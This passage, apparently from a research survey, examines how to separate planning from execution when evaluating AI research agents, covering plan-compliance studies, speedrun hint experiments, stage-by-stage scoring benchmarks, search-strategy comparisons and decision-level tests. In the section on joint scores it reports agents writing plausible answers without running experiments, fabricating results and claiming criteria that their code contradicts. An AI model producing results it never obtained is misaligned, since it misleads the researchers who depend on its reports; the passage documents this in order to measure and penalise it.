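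Compliance was higher in runs that fixed the bug, but this may be partly because agents can follow the plan more easily when the bug is easy. The experiments that changed the plan are better evidence that plans have an effect. Liu and colleagues found that, compared with having no plan, agents did better with the standard plan and worse with a poor one. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced violations and led to more fixes.

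Adding sensible phases to a plan could make results worse. One variant told agents to run the project's existing tests before looking for the bug and again after validating the fix, which is normal good practice. Performance fell when the additions didn't match how the model already tended to work. In a fixed-executor test of research plans, a planner that adds a necessary control might lose points for the same reason.

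The compliance score records which phases occurred, not how well the agent did them. Writing and running a new test before the edit counts as reproducing the bug, even if the test is unrelated to the bug. For a research plan, an evaluator would also need to check the content of each step, such as whether code meant to remove random messages chooses them at random.

### Plans that agents declare and then abandon

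Agents often fail to follow plans even when they wrote them. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (September 2026) had three models write a plan for each task and then carry it out in an ordinary loop of acting and observing. The tasks came from four benchmarks covering websites, software repair and a simulated household. A program then checked whether each run completed the declared steps in order, allowing extra actions in between.

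Oota and colleagues report that 22–45% of runs kept the declared structure on three of the benchmarks, although their detailed results include a lower figure of 12% for Gemma-4-26B on software repair. On the fourth benchmark, WebArena, 42–68% of runs kept it. Runs kept the structure less often when plans were longer. On software repair, Qwen3.6-35B kept the structure of 48% of its shortest plans, 22% of those with four or five steps and 6% of those with eight to ten.

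Some of these departures were probably good decisions. If the first step shows that the second is pointless, a sensible agent skips the second, and the program counts this as a violation. But the numbers are too low to assume that a fixed executor followed a plan just because the plan was in its prompt, and research plans are usually longer than these.

Oota and colleagues also built executors that enforce a plan's structure. For example, one divides the task into subgoals and hands them to separate workers, and another carries out several candidate plans and keeps the most promising run. With the same language model, enforcing the structure raised the success rate over the ordinary loop from 0.48 to 0.92 in the simulated household and from 0.36 to 0.44 on software repair. An evaluator must therefore hold the software around the model fixed, as well as the model itself.

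To find out whether agents failed because they chose the wrong kind of plan, the team ran every kind of plan on every task. Suppose the agent's own choices solve five tasks out of ten, the best single kind solves six, and eight are solvable with at least one kind. Better choices could then gain up to three tasks, but these executors can't solve the other two with any of the kinds tested. In the actual results, the agents' own choices did worse than always using the best single kind, for every model on every benchmark. The same procedure would work for research, with several plans for each goal instead of several kinds of plan.

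### A deliberately bare executor

An evaluator can also limit what the executor can do, so that it repairs fewer flaws in the plans. Srivastava, Khojastepour and colleagues (2026) did this in *GRASP* when they compared a new planning system with other planners on calendar scheduling, logic puzzles and science questions. Their execution software, RunAgent, can normally generate constraints and check its own work against them. They switched those features off, explaining that they didn't want verification to compensate for poor plans. For each step of a plan, RunAgent could only call a language model or run Python code, and it corrected errors only when a program failed to run.

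Evaluators of research plans could sensibly copy this precaution. But a language model still has to interpret vague steps, so some repair remains. Like the weak executor in the invented example, a bare executor also favours planners who spell everything out and penalises omissions that any competent researcher would fill in. The resulting ranking may therefore be wrong for plans meant for a strong agent or an experienced team.

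A planner can also do part of the executor's work before the test begins. GRASP first solves the particular problem and then extracts the steps from the solution. Srivastava and colleagues try to leave the solution's details out of the plan, but on a logic puzzle, the right steps in the right order may be most of the answer. This is less of a risk in research, because a planner can't know the result of an experiment that nobody has run.

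### How much a plan should specify

A plan's level of detail also affects how work is divided between the planner and the executor. If the plan contains only a goal and a rough approach, the executor must do the planning, and the test mostly measures the executor. If it contains finished code, the planner has done the coding. The ideas in the experiment by Si and colleagues are closer to finished code. Many specify the file and function to edit and give exact formulas and settings, although they contain no hypotheses or controls.

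A reasonable rule is that the plan should specify every decision that affects what the team can conclude, and leave the rest to the executor. For the project on mislabelled customer messages, it should set the comparison with random removal, the share of messages to remove, the test data and the number of repetitions. It can leave out how to store the errors or which library to use. The evaluator can then check the code against the specified decisions and treat any difference as a departure from the plan.

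More detail makes a plan longer, and agents are less likely to complete long plans in order. The studies of compliance suggest that the best amount of detail depends on the executor, but they cover software repair and web tasks. None varies the amount of detail in a research plan while holding its scientific content fixed.

### Plans in the executor's own style

A fixed executor might favour plans from its own model, because it shares the planner's vocabulary, assumptions and working habits. If so, choosing GPT-5 as the executor would help GPT-5 as a planner. For two models X and Y, a crossed test gives a direct measure:

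own-plan advantage = (*S*XX + *S*YY − *S*XY − *S*YX) / 2

Here *S*XY is the score when model X plans and model Y executes. General skill at planning or executing cancels out, and a positive value means the models do better with their own plans.

For GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on the web tasks, with plans written as lists of steps, the measure is (5.1 + 5.7 − 10.7 − 7.0) / 2, or about −3.5 points, which means they did better with each other's plans. Each of the three executors solved the fewest tasks when it used its own model's plans. Zambrano and colleagues suggest that models have complementary strengths in the two roles. The pattern is weaker when the score counts every attempt rather than whether a planner-executor pair ever solved a task, and Qwen then did best with its own plans.

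In software repair, by contrast, agents did worse when given extra steps that conflicted with how they usually work. Sonnet's higher completion rate on its own GRPO ideas could also reflect a preference for its own plans, but GPT-5 being a weaker executor would explain it equally well. Nobody yet knows whether the bias exists for research plans or how large it is. Having a third model rewrite all the plans in one style would remove differences in wording, but not in assumptions. Using executors from at least two companies would show whether the ranking depends on the executor.

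The largest gap is the lack of a machine learning study that tests several planners with each of several executors and evaluates the plans by experimental results instead of a judge's opinion. Such a study would be feasible with short experiments. Five planners, three executors, 20 goals and four runs of each combination make 1,200 runs. If each were a 25-minute nanoGPT run on eight GPUs, the total would be about 4,000 GPU-hours, roughly twice what one pass through MLE-bench uses. But if each plan compared three conditions and repeated each one five times, as the plan for the mislabelled messages does, the total would be 60,000 GPU-hours.

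## Giving one agent more or less of the plan

An evaluator can also test planning with a single agent. The evaluator keeps the task, scaffold and budget the same and varies only whether the agent receives none, part or all of a plan. If the agent does much better with an expert's plan than with its own, its planning was holding it back. The difference between the two scores is its planning deficit.

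### Dividing up the lost points

Suppose a full solution scores 100, and an agent scores 25 with its own plan and 50 with an expert's. The simplest reading is that the agent loses 25 points to planning, because the expert's plan recovers them, and the other 50 to execution, because it still misses them with that plan.

This reading assumes that planning and execution don't interact, so that a better plan adds the same number of points whoever carries it out. An expert who carried out the agent's plan would then score 75. But the effects might multiply instead:

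score = 100 × plan quality × execution quality

The expert's plan has a quality of 1, so the agent's execution must have a quality of 0.5. The agent's own plan must then also have a quality of 0.5, so an expert who carried it out would score only 50.

| | Agent executes | Expert executes, if effects add | Expert executes, if effects multiply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's plan | 25 | 75 | 50 |
| Expert's plan | 50 | 100 | 100 |

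If the effects multiply, the split of the loss between planning and execution depends on which the evaluator corrects first. Correcting the plan first gains 25 points, and then correcting the execution gains 50. If the order is reversed, so are the gains. The agent is equally bad at both, but the simple reading attributes twice as much of the loss to execution. The two scores in the first column fit both cases, so a further run, in which an expert carries out the agent's plan, is the only way to distinguish them.

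The interaction can also make the deficit negative, even when the agent doesn't plan better than the expert. An expert's plan may call for code that the agent can't write, and the agent then scores lower with that plan than with its own modest one.

This method also counts some planning mistakes as execution, such as a bad reaction to a failed experiment.

### Plans from stronger models in software repair

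Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, compared how an agent worked with no plan, with its own plan and with a stronger model's plan. The tasks were 500 real software issues from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, not research projects. The agent was always Qwen3-Coder-30B running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, with up to 100 turns to fix each issue. With no plan, it received only the issue description. In the other two conditions, the agent or the stronger model first wrote a plan of at most eight steps, which the agent then had to follow.

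| Author of the plan | Issues resolved (%) | Gain over no plan (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | 42.8 | |
| The agent itself | 48.2 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 49.2 | 6.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.2–56.0 | 11.4–13.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.8 | 15.0 |

Opus has two scores because the team tried two settings for which models Claude Code could use internally. Thangarajah and colleagues emphasise the 15-point gain over no plan. The planning deficit is smaller, at 9.6 points, because the agent could already gain 5.4 points by writing its own plan.

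The agent attempted each issue once per condition. If the scores came from independent samples, the difference between two scores would have a standard error of about 3 points, so the 9.6-point difference is unlikely to be luck. The larger Qwen model's plans beat the agent's own by only five issues, which is too few to mean much. Sonnet's lead over Opus is nine to 18 issues and could also be luck. Thangarajah and colleagues suggest that Sonnet's plans may be more explicit and so easier for a small model to follow, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

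The conditions also differ in how much exploration they allowed. The planner could spend up to 500 turns exploring the code, without changing it, before writing a plan. The agent with no plan had to explore within the 100 turns it had for the repair. Some of the 5.4-point gain may therefore come from the extra time spent reading the code. A planner that explores for that long may also find the fault and name it in the plan, which would give the agent a diagnosis as well as a list of steps.

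The benefit of planning also depends on the scaffold. The agent gained 5.4 points from writing its own plan in Claude Code, but only 1.4 in OpenCode and 1.8 in mini-swe-agent, a minimal scaffold of about 100 lines.

An agent that receives no plan still plans as it works. Thangarajah and colleagues trained an agent on the planning phases of 576 successful repairs by another model, GLM-4.7. The agent then resolved 53.8% of issues without writing a plan, 11 percentage points more than before training. They conclude that it had learned better habits for dividing up work. It may also have learned to find its way around this kind of code, and they didn't run the comparisons that would distinguish these explanations, such as training on the execution phases alone.

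### Nineteen speedrun records with and without hints

In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025) varied how much help they gave an agent on machine learning research tasks. The tasks come from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed loss on eight H100 GPUs as fast as possible. Between June 2024 and May 2025, a series of 21 records cut the time from 45 minutes to under three.

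For each task, the agent receives the training script of one record and has to match the speed of the next. One improvement came entirely from a newer version of PyTorch, the software library the scripts use, so Zhao and colleagues left it out, leaving 19 tasks.

The agent may also get a hint about how the next record was achieved. There are three formats: pseudocode (an outline of the code change), a description in ordinary prose, and a short text written like a research paper. The model DeepSeek-R1 drafted the hints, and people checked and corrected them. The score is the share of the speed-up that the agent recovers:

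share recovered = (old record's time − agent's time) / (old record's time − new record's time)

If the old record is 10 minutes, the new one is 8 and the agent reaches 9.2, it has recovered 0.8 minutes of the 2-minute improvement, or 40%.

Zhao and colleagues tested four models with five ways of searching for a solution, from independent attempts to a branching search that debugs failed code. They tried every combination three times, for 6,840 runs averaging about ten hours each. Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the speed-up on average. The next table shows the results with hints, averaged over the five search methods.

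| Model | Pseudocode (%) | Prose (%) | Short paper (%) | All three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 41 | 20 | 16 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13 | 7 | 13 | 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19 | 16 | 18 | 20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 | 9 | 18 | 23 |

The best result came from o3-mini, which recovered only 46% of the speed-up with all three hints and its best search method. The hints had told it what to change, so these 2025 models had a serious execution problem.

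DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, which makes its planning deficit negative. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it tried to code the complicated changes in the hints and introduced bugs. Without a hint, it often left the script unchanged. It did much better with all three hints, so the sign of the deficit depends on how the evaluator writes the plan.

More information didn't always help the other models either. For o3-mini, adding the prose and the short paper to the pseudocode lowered the average from 41% to 36%. One record depended on FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool that may have been too new for the models to know. When the team added its documentation to the prompt, o3-mini's recovery on that task fell from 10% to 6% and R1's from 9% to 7%.

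Starting from a human script also helps the agent. In a separate experiment, o3-mini built on its own earlier code instead of the human record's script, with all the hints available. It recovered about 60% of the first speed-up, 20% of the second and none of the third. When it started from the human script, it recovered about 60% of the second. Results on the 19 separate tasks therefore overstate how far the agent would get on one continuous project.

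Contamination can make the planning deficit look smaller than it is. The records are public, so a model's training data may include the next record. That data would already contain what the hint provides, which would raise the model's score without hints. Zhao and colleagues couldn't rule this out for their models, and the risk is greater for newer ones.

### Newer models on the speedrun

There seem to be no published results for 2026 models on the 19 tasks with hints, so it is unclear how much hints would help them. Other tests show how current models perform without hints.

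*Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026), from the AI company Prime Intellect, tested 18 frontier models on a different track of the speedrun. Agents could change only the optimizer (the rule that updates the model's weights) and related settings, and the score was the number of training steps needed to reach the target loss. They had no internet access and knew only that a better method existed. The starting script needed 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726, closing 81.7% of the gap between the starting script and the record. Claude Opus 5 closed 53.6%, GPT-5.6 Sol 35.9% and GPT-5.5 8.1%.

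These figures can't be compared with the 20% from 2025 because the task and the metric are different. Each is also its model's best result, since Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs and continued only the most promising, sometimes for more than a week. Coding agents did less well on *NanoGPT-Bench*, from the company Intology, where they recovered 9.3% of human progress and used most of their compute to tune settings. In July, METR (2026) compared the cost of human and agent work on the speedrun and estimated that people become better value than agents at a budget somewhere between $0 and $3,000.

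Prime Intellect reports that almost all the models found the same winning ideas and differed mainly in how they tested them. Weaker models gave up on an idea after one unlucky run, or took a crash in their own code as evidence against it. If this is right, telling a weaker model the winning idea would help it less than telling it how many times to test each idea before dropping it. A full research plan includes both, so it helps different agents for different reasons.

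### Supplying steps and supplying a discovery

A speedrun hint describes a change that somebody has already shown to work. Without the hint, the agent has to find that change among many plausible ones that would do nothing, so decomposition can't account for all of the gain from the hint.

The project on mislabelled customer messages contains both kinds of information. If removing the messages with the largest early errors turns out to raise accuracy, that is a discovery. Training a fresh model on the remaining messages, comparing it with one trained after random removal, and repeating everything five times are steps. An agent that knows only the discovery may get high accuracy without learning anything about how to organise the project.

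Some speedrun tasks leave little to break into steps once the agent knows the discovery. In an April note, METR (2026) classified the 77 records set by March 2026 by where their ideas came from. The record that used FlexAttention was 30% faster than the one before, and it essentially just switched to that new tool. Of the first 20 records, only the one that introduced the Muon optimizer rested on an idea invented for the speedrun. The others imported or adapted existing techniques. The agent therefore mostly learns from the benchmark's hints which known technique works for the task, and finding that technique was often the hard part.

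A hint can also supply part of the implementation. The pseudocode and the prose describe the same change, but o3-mini recovered 41% with the pseudocode and 20% with the prose. Both reveal which change works, so that knowledge can't explain the 21-point difference. The pseudocode probably helped more because it is closer to finished code, which would mean much of o3-mini's gain came from help with execution. The other models show a much smaller difference.

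The software repair plans and SciCode's background notes have the same ambiguity. For example, a repair plan that names the faulty function contains a diagnosis.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) offers suggestive evidence that discoveries matter. It describes an earlier experiment on the optimizer track with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. When the agents could read other contestants' submissions, Opus reached 2,930 steps, against a human baseline of 2,990. In a session where every idea had to pass a novelty check, neither agent improved on the baseline. But the novelty rule also excluded known ideas that the agents might have thought of themselves. The sessions also began from different code, and people intervened about 100 times in total, so the experiment doesn't show how much the submissions helped.

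### A control for what the hint contains

Supplying the discovery and the steps independently would separate their effects. An agent would attempt each task with neither, with only the discovery, with only the steps, and with both. The scores here are invented.

| | No steps supplied | Steps supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement not named | 15 | 20 |
| Improvement named | 35 | 45 |

In the full table, naming the improvement adds 20 points by itself and the steps add 5 by themselves. Giving the agent both adds 30, from 15 to 45, so 5 of those points appear only when it has both. An evaluator who ran only the usual comparison, 15 against 45, might credit the whole gain to the plan's decomposition.

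For the FlexAttention record, one sentence can give the agent the improvement by telling it to replace the existing attention code with FlexAttention. A plan that gives the steps but not the improvement could tell the agent to measure which part of training takes longest, list known ways to speed it up, try each briefly with three random seeds, combine the ones that help, and confirm the result with full runs. An agent that gains a lot from these steps has trouble organising a search. Giving only the steps is also the condition closest to new research, where nobody can supply the discovery.

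The person who writes the steps must not know the new record. Otherwise they might write "measure the attention layers first" and give away part of the answer. To check for this, the evaluator could ask a model to guess the improvement from the starting script alone, and then from the script and the steps together. If the second guess is right much more often, the steps contain part of the discovery.

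Prompt length also needs a control, because Zhao and colleagues think the extra length itself helped R1. A fifth condition could add equally long text irrelevant to the task. Running five conditions on 19 tasks three times each takes 285 runs for each model and search method, fewer than the 342 that Zhao and colleagues used.

*SciResearch-Eval* (2026) comes closest to this control. Its agents estimate physical quantities using a simulator that may be wrong, and the experiment was meant to distinguish a model that doesn't think of a method from one that can't carry it out. Three Claude 5.5 models received one of three short hints: general advice on scientific practice, a warning to widen their estimated ranges because the simulator might be biased, or the full strategy used by a more successful model, Astra. Stating the method helped when it only required adjusting a single setting. The general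 advice resembles giving an agent the steps without the discovery, but the strategy hint combines the key insight with instructions for using it, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two an agent was missing.

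## Scoring the planning decisions inside a complete run

A score for a plan written in advance leaves out the planning decisions that researchers make once results arrive. Running the plan through a fixed executor leaves them out too, because the planner's work ends before the first result.

Suppose the filter in the project on mislabelled customer messages removes a fifth of the messages and catches 21% of the wrong labels. Removing a fifth at random would catch about 20%, so the filter is nearly useless. Two planners who could have written identical plans at the start may respond to this result differently. One designs a new filter. The other first checks whether the recorded errors belong to the right messages and finds a bug within ten minutes.

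### Marks for each stage

An evaluator can let an agent carry out a complete experiment, then mark each stage separately. Kon, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Curie* with 46 questions about language model reasoning, vector search, cloud computing and machine learning training. Curie is also the name of their agent, in which one component designs and revises the experiments while others write and run the code.

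Three months later, much the same team built a larger test, *EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025), with 461 tasks drawn from 51 papers presented at two leading machine learning conferences in 2024. The agent gets the research question, a general description of the method, and the paper's code with the important scripts removed. *MLR-Bench* (2025) starts from an open research question and divides the work into an idea, a proposal, experiments and a paper.

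| | Design | Implementation | Execution | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curie | Whether the general plan addresses the question | Whether the code follows the agent's own plan | Whether the code runs and gives consistent results | Whether the answer matches the known one |
| EXP-Bench | Share of the required variables, constants and procedures included | Share of the required code components included | Whether the code runs in a clean environment and produces the expected outputs | Whether the answer matches the paper's |
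| MLR-Bench | Separate ratings of the idea and the proposal | One rating for the experiments | Part of the same rating | Part of the rating of the paper |

Curie and EXP-Bench score implementation against different standards. In Curie, people compare the code with the agent's own plan, so an agent that faithfully codes a useless plan passes. The same agent fails in EXP-Bench, where a judge model compares the code with what the published experiment needed.

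None of these marks directly scores the decision to change a plan after a bad result. Kon and colleagues say their EXP-Bench tasks don't yet capture the iterative, unpredictable path of real research. Stage marks can help locate a failure, but they only partly answer the objection about revised plans.

### Joint scores and averages

The average of the stage scores can be high even if no run succeeds from beginning to end. A joint score counts only the runs that pass every stage. Suppose an agent passes each of four stages in half of its runs. Its average is 50%. Its joint score is also 50% if the same runs pass every time, about 6% if the stages are independent, and 0% if every run fails somewhere. For *k* stages with pass rates *r*₁ to *r*ₖ,

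*r*₁ + … + *r*ₖ − (*k* − 1) ≤ joint score ≤ smallest *r*,

where a negative lower limit counts as zero.

On EXP-Bench, the joint scores were near the bottom of this range. The next table shows results for OpenHands, a general coding agent, with three models from 2024 and early 2025.

| Model | Design (%) | Implementation (%) | Code runs (%) | Right code that runs (%) | Conclusion (%) | Everything correct (%) |
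|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 18.4 | 20.3 | 15.0 | 2.9 | 21.0 | 0.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.0 | 35.0 | 33.2 | 14.9 | 13.4 | 0.4 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 18.2 | 19.5 | 26.8 | 0.0 | 15.7 | 0.0 |

With o3-mini, the agent averaged 18.7% over the four stages but got everything right only 0.5% of the time. Nova Pro's code ran in more than a quarter of the checks, but none of the code that ran was right for the experiment.

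Kon and colleagues found that OpenHands often wrote plausible answers without running the experiment, and still earned marks for design and implementation. A joint score removes this credit. For AstaBench, another test of complete projects, Zhang and colleagues describe a control agent called Faker, which runs no experiments and earns partial credit for individual steps but completes no whole task. They also report that in 16% of AstaBench's checks, the paper appeared to satisfy a criterion, but the code or other files contradicted this. Fabricated results were also common on MLR-Bench, in projects with coherent ideas and well-structured papers. An average over its stages would therefore reward those projects for the idea and the writing.

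Kon and colleagues also prefer joint scores because they vary less than single marks, but this support is weaker than it sounds because scores near zero have little room to vary. If each run either passes or fails, the standard deviation is 40 points at a pass rate of 20% and 10 points at a pass rate of 1%. Scores near zero also make agents hard to compare. o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet differ by 0.1 points in joint score but by almost 15 in implementation score. An evaluator needs the joint score to know whether an agent can do the work and the stage scores to find out where it fails.

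The team also sorted the errors into types. Missing code components had a prevalence of 39.7%, faulty software environments 29.4%, and incomplete or misclassified experimental variables 16.1%. The percentages for all the types add up to well over 100, so they aren't shares of a single total and don't establish that planning causes fewer failures than coding.

### Why nearly every design passed

The Curie study has the largest gap between design and outcome. Its three agents all used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and attempted each question five times.

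| Agent | Design (%) | Code runs (%) | Code follows plan (%) | Correct conclusion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curie | 97.9 | 78.1 | 73.4 | 36.1 |
| OpenHands | 83.6 | 32.4 | 40.2 | 10.5 |
| Magentic-One | 82.9 | 6.8 | 35.2 | 2.3 |

The design stage was probably easy, so the table is weak evidence that these agents could already plan experiments and failed only at carrying them out. Each task states the question, constraints, general set-up and background knowledge, and includes starter code. Kon and colleagues say that all the agents did well on design because the tasks are relatively straightforward and don't need iterative refinement, although elsewhere in the paper they describe the tasks as requiring it.

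The marking was probably lenient too, because a judge model gave each design a single yes or no, and a general plan can address a question without being good enough to answer it. Kon and colleagues checked some of the judge's marks against experts and refined its instructions, but they don't report the rate of agreement in the main text.

The stage scores give some indirect evidence of leniency. By the formula for joint scores, at least 49% of the Curie agent's runs passed design, execution and implementation together. Only 36% reached the right conclusion, so at least 13% of all runs had an approved design and working code that followed it, but a wrong answer. In some, the agent may have misread good results. In others, the plan may have been too weak to answer the question, perhaps because it tested too few settings, but still passed on design.

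OpenHands allows a rough comparison between the two benchmarks. It passed 83.6% of the design checks in the Curie study, but its design scores on EXP-Bench ranged from 6.8% to 20.6% with five other models. The tasks and models differ, so the gap can't be attributed to lenient marking alone. EXP-Bench may also be too strict, because its design marks depend on one published experiment. Its list of design errors includes additions missing from the reference solution, so a sensible extra control could presumably count as an error. Having experts mark the Curie designs against itemised criteria would help show whether the high score reflects easy tasks or lenient marking.

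### Changing only the search strategy

*FML-bench* comes closer to scoring planning as it happens, because the agents it tests differ mainly in how they decide what to try next. The May 2026 version, by Qiran Zou, Hou Hei Lam and colleagues, has 18 tasks in ten areas of machine learning: generalisation, data efficiency, representation learning, continual learning, causality, robustness, privacy, fairness, unlearning and federated learning. In each task, the agent tries to improve a working method from a public codebase.

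At every step, the agent proposes a change, a shared editor makes it with a single model call, and a shared program runs the experiment and reports the result. Each agent keeps its own prompts, memory and rule for choosing what to build on. Every agent uses GPT-5.4 and gets 100 steps. Only validation runs count as steps, so there is no limit on how long an agent can think between them. Six agents attempted every task three times, for 324 runs.

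The framework then takes the version with the best validation score and tests it once on data the agent has never used. Without this held-out test, an agent could raise its score by trying a hundred versions and keeping the one that did best by chance. Validation and test improvement differed by an average of 0.025 to 0.045, depending on the agent, which is as large as many of the differences between agents.

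When a higher metric is better, the score is

improvement = max(0, (agent's result − starting result) / |best possible − worst possible|).

For example, raising accuracy from 45.3% to 73.0% scores 0.277. An agent that makes the method worse scores zero. The win rate in the next table is the share of an agent's comparisons with other agents, across all tasks, that it wins outright.

| Agent | How it chooses what to try | Average improvement | Win rate (%) |
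|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptiveSearch | Starts like Autoresearch, then opens up to three branches when progress stalls | 0.208 | 58.6 |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Searches a tree in four stages and keeps a journal of past experiments | 0.193 | 56.2 |
| Autoresearch | Keeps a change only if the validation score rises | 0.192 | 56.2 |
| AIDE | Improves the best version so far or repairs a broken one | 0.178 | 49.4 |
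| OpenEvolve | Evolves several populations of programs | 0.151 | 52.8 |
| The AI Scientist v1 | Lists its ideas at the start and tries each in turn | 0.132 | 40.4 |
| AIRA | Balances promising branches against little-tried ones | 0.132 | 28.4 |

The simplest strategy, Autoresearch, nearly tied with one of the most complex. Zou and colleagues say both scored well above the other four original agents, but AIDE was only 0.014 behind Autoresearch. Single tasks also strongly affect the averages. On a task about protecting the privacy of training data, Autoresearch scored 0.575 and OpenEvolve 0.032, a gap that accounts for about three-quarters of the difference between their averages.

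The AI Scientist v1 is the closest of these agents to a one-shot planner, because no idea on its list depends on how the earlier ones turned out. Its successor, which learns from earlier results, scored 0.061 higher. This may be because revising a plan helps, but the two versions also differ in other ways, and AIRA, which revises constantly, did no better than v1.

Zou and colleagues attribute the near-tie to differences in how easily agents could find improvements on each task. Autoresearch came first, with 0.349, on the nine tasks where agents gained most for a given amount of change to the code, but it averaged 0.035 on the other nine and came sixth of seven. An agent that accepts only immediate gains can get stuck when most changes fail. But the team calculated how easy each task was from the agents' own results, so the grouping depends partly on the performance it is meant to explain.

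They built AdaptiveSearch to test this explanation. It switches to several branches if its improvement has risen by no more than 0.025 over the last 50 steps. Each branch starts from one of the best versions so far, and its first idea must use a different mechanism from the others. AdaptiveSearch came second on the easier tasks (0.345) and first on the harder ones (0.071). But they designed it after seeing how the other agents did on these 18 tasks, and one of its settings uses measurements from those runs, so its lead of 0.015 needs confirming on new tasks.

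### What the process measures add

Zou and colleagues also recorded twelve measures of how each run went. Four rely on a model that turns each version of the code into a point in space, with similar programs close together. The table gives each measure's rank correlation with the final test score, first over all runs, then within each group of nine tasks.

| Measure | All tasks | Easier tasks | Harder tasks |
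|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of versions from their centre | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Number of distinct kinds of solution, per valid step | 0.01 | −0.05 | 0.03 |
| Greatest distance from the starting code | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Number of directions explored | −0.14 | −0.12 | −0.07 |
| Difference between validation and test improvement | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.18 |
| Share of steps with a valid result | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
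| Best improvement so far, averaged over the run | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| Step of the first improvement | −0.29 | −0.44 | 0.02 |
| Step of the best result | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.18 |
| Share of the gain made in the second half | −0.04 | −0.02 | 0.24 |
| Model tokens used | −0.01 | 0.09 | −0.07 |
| Hours taken | −0.09 | 0.17 | 0.07 |

Zou and colleagues conclude that early progress and focused exploration are associated with better results, while variety and cost are not. The evidence for early progress is good on the easier tasks. On the harder ones, the timing of the first improvement made no difference, and runs that made more of their gains late tended to do better. The 0.78 figure is partly a result of how the measure is defined, as the team acknowledges, because an average of the best result so far rises with the final result.

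The evidence for focused exploration is weak. The correlations for distance from the starting code and number of directions are small overall and not statistically significant in either group of tasks. Some of the overall relationship may reflect differences between tasks rather than between good and bad searches. For example, longer runs did slightly better within each group but slightly worse overall, because the harder tasks took longer and had lower scores. To learn which planning habits help, an evaluator should compare runs on the same task.

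Making the agents comparable also meant removing parts of them, such as their own code editors and literature search, so these scores may understate what the complete systems can do.

### The next step after a detour

Anthropic tested decisions one at a time rather than through a final score, which combines many of them. From sessions between January and March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing, it picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a wrong turn that the session later recovered from. Various Claude models read only the work up to each moment and suggested what to do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the suggestion or the researcher's next step was better.

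Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) did so 64% of the time. With 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of about 8 or 9 points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Every moment in the set is one where the researcher chose badly, so the 51% doesn't mean Opus 4.5 was as good as the researchers. A model could beat many of these choices just by suggesting a reasonable alternative. Anthropic says the test isn't a like-for-like comparison and uses the researcher's choice as a fixed baseline for comparing models.

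In a footnote, Anthropic reports the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong. The models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If a share *m* of all decisions were detours and the rest were strong moves, a model with these win rates would beat the researcher in

0.64*m* + 0.20(1 − *m*)

of them. At *m* = 10%, that is about 24%, and the model would win half the time only if 68% of the researcher's decisions were detours. This is a rough calculation, since many real decisions are neither mistakes nor especially strong, and a model that suggests the same strong move as the researcher can't beat it.

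Anthropic ran the control set to check for bias in the judge. A Claude judge that always picked Claude's suggestions would have picked them here too, so the 20% result rules out that bias, but it doesn't rule out hindsight bias. In both sets, the judge can see whether the researcher's choice worked out, and it may mark down a sensible choice that happened to fail. In the project on mislabelled messages, checking for a bug is sensible even if there turns out to be none, but a judge that has read the whole session might rate the check as a waste of time.

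Nobody carried out the models' suggestions. The judge can use the eventual solution to recognise a suggestion that points the same way, but it has to guess where any other suggestion would have led. An evaluator could reduce this reliance on hindsight and guesswork by asking experts to judge the options without seeing the outcome, and by restarting some sessions from the chosen moment to try both steps. Restarting is feasible when the next step takes minutes, as it often does in debugging.

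Selection and hindsight affect every model in the test, so the rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence than either figure alone. A newer model might still score higher because the judge favors how it explains its suggestions.

### Separate roles for separate decisions

In a normal agent, one model decides what might be true, which test to run and how to run it, often in the same passage of text. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes an agent called Albert that keeps these decisions apart. Rowstron and Chadha built it at ARIA, a British government agency that funds research.

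After initial exploration, a component called the Theorist proposes several hypotheses and an experiment for each. The Director chooses which hypothesis to test next or decides that the work is finished. The Technician runs the chosen experiment and has instructions not to invent its own plan. The Chronicler summarises the records when they grow too long.

Because of this separation, an evaluator reading the records can often tell why a run failed. If the correct hypothesis never appears in the Theorist's proposals, the agent failed to think of it. If it appears several times but the Director always chooses another, the agent chose its tests badly. If the Director chose the right test but the Technician used the wrong settings, the failure was in execution. The Chronicler may also leave an important result out of its summary, and later decisions may then have been reasonable given what remained.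 The evaluator therefore has to judge each component by the information it received.

Rowstron and Chadha tested Albert in five simulated worlds, each with about five hidden rules that differ from those on Earth, so that a model couldn't answer from memory. The agent had up to 24 hours to find the rules by experiment. In the chemistry world, GPT-5.5 found all five rules and Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the world of causal relationships, Gemini found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five in ecology, physics or genetics.

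These scores count the rules found in the best of three runs, with no penalty for false ones, so on their own they don't distinguish bad hypotheses from bad tests. An evaluator could get two planning scores from Albert's records by counting how often the correct hypothesis was available and how often the Director chose to test it. Changing the model in one role at a time would show how much that role matters.

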